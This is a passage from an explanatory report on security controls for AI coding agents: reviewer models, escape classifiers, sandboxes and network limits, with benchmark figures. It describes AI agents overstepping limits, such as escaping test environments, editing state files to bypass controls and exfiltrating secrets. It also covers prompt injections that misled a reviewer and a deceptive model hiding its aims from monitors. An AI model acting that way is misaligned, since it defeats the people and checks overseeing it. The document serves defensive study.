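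The reviewer thus approved about 99% of requests, a larger share than Claude Code's users approve. An approval rate alone can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. OpenAI's measure of false alarms has a related weakness, because it counts how often the reviewer agrees with users' approvals, some of which may have been mistakes.

On synthetic tests, auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code or send data out. It caught 90.2% of injections when the test also included deleting and altering data, although OpenAI considered most of the extra misses minor. Unlike auto mode's classifier, auto-review can read tool results and look up missing facts, which gives it more information but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's testers misled it into approving commands.

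Trębacz and colleagues also warn that auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write an innocent-looking request, or cause harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never examines its actions.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) independently measured the effect of adding a reviewing model. They ran six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on tasks with planted instructions. When the agents approved every permission request automatically, 95.6% of the harmful effects the researchers checked for occurred. When a separate model reviewed the requests, 29.2% occurred, but the agents also met fewer of the tasks' legitimate requirements (77.1% instead of 95.4%). All six agents used the same model, GLM-5.2, and this comparison involved only two tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other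 products.

### A classifier that ends the task

After its July 2026 incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier to stop escapes from test environments. It also reacts when a model unexpectedly gets internet access. Unlike auto mode, it ends the task after the first block.

Auto mode lets the agent try again because users want their work finished, but ending a test is much less disruptive. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its training environments, but had to modify it so that training would not reward models for evading it.

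Anthropic has not published a miss rate or a false alarm rate for either version. It also moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests into stronger sandboxes instead of relying on those versions alone. Before the incidents, it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

A sandbox makes many permission requests unnecessary. Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to let the agent read files and write inside its project, while denying it network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. That figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented, and Anthropic's engineers may configure their sandboxes better than most customers would.

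The sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any password it can read. If an agent can alter system files, it could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network.

Anthropic isolates its agents in three ways, depending on the product:

- **A temporary container.** When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, it does so on Anthropic's servers, in an environment that lasts for one session. It can't reach the user's own files, so it can do little damage but also less useful work.
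- **A sandbox with a person in charge.** Claude Code works on the developer's computer. The user can approve exceptions to the limits, which assumes that the user understands the commands.
- **A virtual machine.** Claude Cowork's users can't be expected to judge a line of code that deletes files, so the limits don't depend on their approval. The virtual machine contains only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's passwords stay outside.

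Anthropic recommends restricting an agent's environment before working on the model's behaviour. Training and classifiers make a harmful action less likely, while a boundary around the environment can make it impossible, whether the action starts with an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. The phishing exercise was one reason for this advice.

Isolating an agent can make it harder to monitor and the product less reliable. Companies install security software that watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, which Anthropic admits is not the same as live monitoring. In the first version of Cowork, the agent also ran inside the virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out of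 the virtual machine and kept only the code that the agent runs inside it.

The parts that Anthropic wrote itself proved weakest. Widely used isolation software held up, but Anthropic's own proxy for outgoing traffic let files leave through an approved address. A company that builds its own controls for agents should probably expect similar problems, because attackers will have tested its code far less than an established sandbox.

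Zhu and colleagues measured how such limits affect security and useful work. In their network tests, a package that the agent had to install, or a reporting tool it had to run, tried to send a secret to an outsider. Cutting off the network reduced the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the share of legitimate requirements the agents met by 24.5 percentage points. Nearly all of that loss came from steps that needed the network. In other tests, restricting which folders an agent could use reduced the attack success rate by 48.1 percentage points with no loss of useful work.

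Such protection often exists but is off by default. Across 40 coding agents, Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 instances of security features and found that users had to turn on 109 of them.

### A smaller perimeter

A sandbox is also a perimeter, and it creates an implicit trust zone. In OpenAI's example, nearly 93% of the agent's actions ran inside the sandbox without review. Auto mode treats the project folder in much the same way. The first premise of the case against filters, that whatever is inside a perimeter is implicitly trusted, therefore also applies to the products that offer the best alternative.

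A sandbox can enclose much less than Target's network did, which left the tills within reach of a refrigeration contractor's login. It can contain one project and no passwords, so an agent that goes wrong there can do little damage. This follows NIST's advice to shrink the trust zone, in this case around a single program, and the results from Zhu and colleagues support a small enforced boundary over none.

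An agent confined to a small zone can still affect systems outside it if the zone contains files that control them. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents that lacked the usual command for changing a system often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. Auto mode allowed these edits without review because the files were in the project folder. A company that confines an agent therefore has to check what each file inside the boundary can affect elsewhere.

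Boundaries also can't enforce many of the rules people care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) studied the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files, and estimated that at most 16.6% matched a built-in control that could enforce them. A sandbox can keep an agent out of a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the text contains. Such rules need some judgement, so a company may want a reviewing model as well as a sandbox.

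In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly clicking to approve actions, but he would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach. He imagines a package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running a test, using a download program that also secretly steals data. The command looks like ordinary preparation, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. A sandbox without network access would stop the theft, as it did with the similar packages that Zhu and colleagues tested, but it would also block any download the test needed.

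Some agents can't be confined to a small boundary because their job is to change the systems a company most needs to protect. For that work, the Gusto engineer goes back to checking each call by hand. An expert who chooses to examine a few risky commands will probably do better than a paid tester reviewing a fiftieth request, but Anthropic's study did not measure this kind of expert review.
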